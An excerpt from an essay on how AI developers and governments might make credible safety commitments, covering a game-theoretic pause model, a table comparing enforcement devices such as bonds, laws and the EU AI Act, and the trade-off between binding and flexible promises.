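| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Can't start |

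These dates illustrate the mechanism and aren't forecasts, since Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs. The costs also leave out the secrets that inspections might reveal, which other researchers consider a major reason arms control is rare. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Both countries might still race even when a pause could hold.

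Gan also assumes that the follower wins as soon as it overtakes the leader's frozen level. If the leader waited out a 36-month pause while the follower cheated, the leader would fall behind temporarily but still reach the final level of capability first. The agreement is fragile only if a temporary lead can do lasting damage, for example through a military advantage.

Greater danger can also weaken a pause. When Gan uses the 75% risk of catastrophe from the scenario behind the model, racing is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a cheat, so its threat to restart isn't credible. After about six months of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the threat credible, and the pause can hold from then until month 10.4.

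Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example could hold. Limiting the number of chips would help, because in Gan's model the time available to catch a cheat shrinks only as computing power grows. But the countries would have to give up some of the computing power they want for safety research and ordinary customers. They could also agree to a shorter pause and renew it only if monitoring had improved.

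### What each device can do

| Device | Cost of breaking the promise | What others must see | Who enforces it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | The deposit | A breach, such as an uncertified release | The custodian | Winning may be worth more |
| Prize sharing | None directly, but racing gains less | The winner's profits | Courts | The winner may refuse to pay |
| Assurance contract | The penalty in the contract | Who signed and who complies | Courts or a custodian | Competition law and holdouts |
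| OpenAI's charter clause | Reputation | A rival's progress and care | OpenAI | OpenAI decides when it applies |
| Anthropic's trust | Directors may lose their seats | The board's decisions | The trustees | The trust controls seats, not decisions |
| California and New York laws | Fines of $1–3 million and bad publicity | Whether a company follows its framework | State attorneys general | Companies can rewrite the framework |
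| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of revenue, or loss of the market | Whether a company controls serious risks | European Commission | Politicians may weaken it |
| Pause between countries | The other side resumes | Secret training | Each country | More chips leave less time to respond |

The table omits audits and chip inspections because they impose no penalty themselves, but they strengthen the other devices by making a broken promise more likely to be detected. A developer that wanted rivals to believe it could combine several of the devices without waiting for Congress. For example, it could publish a promise and deposit a bond that it would forfeit if an outside auditor found it had broken that promise. None of the leading developers appears to have done so.

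### The cost of being bound

Even a sincere developer may avoid a binding promise because it knows too little about its later models, the reason Karnofsky and Bowman gave. Anthropic found specifying detailed controls for future models "overly rigid" and now asks what a convincing argument for safety would have to show.

A developer can benefit from binding itself to safety because its rivals may then stay safe too. Suppose, in the earlier assurance game, that a developer thinks its rival has a 0.50 chance of staying safe. It should then cut safety, for an average payoff of 2.5. If an unbreakable promise to stay safe would raise that chance to 0.80, making the promise would bring an average payoff of 3.2. But suppose the promise could turn out to be a mistake, and keeping it would then lower the payoff by 5. The promise is worth making only if the chance of a mistake is below 14%.

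Now add an escape clause that lets an independent body release the developer from the promise. A mistake costs only 1, because the developer can get out of it. Rivals trust the promise less, so their chance of staying safe rises only to 0.70, and making the promise earns 2.8. The developer should make this weaker promise if the chance of a mistake is below 30%. At 20%, the flexible promise is worth making and the unbreakable one isn't. (The result depends on the independent body. If the developer could release itself, its rivals might not change their behaviour at all.)

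A developer could therefore commit more firmly to a procedure for changing a promise than to the promise's details. For example, it might deposit a bond that it forfeits if it weakens a safeguard without giving six months' notice, or without an outside reviewer agreeing that the old rule had become unworkable. Rivals would then have time to respond, and the developer could still correct a mistake.

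Developers can also start with small promises. Schelling observed that people who don't trust each other enough for one large exchange can often manage a series of small ones, because cheating on any one of them gains little and puts the rest at risk. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research could become part of such a series. If OpenAI matched it and both companies let outsiders check, each would risk falling two weeks behind, and they could try a month next time. The method stops working once a single step is large enough to decide the race, because a developer that cheats on that step has no later exchanges to lose.
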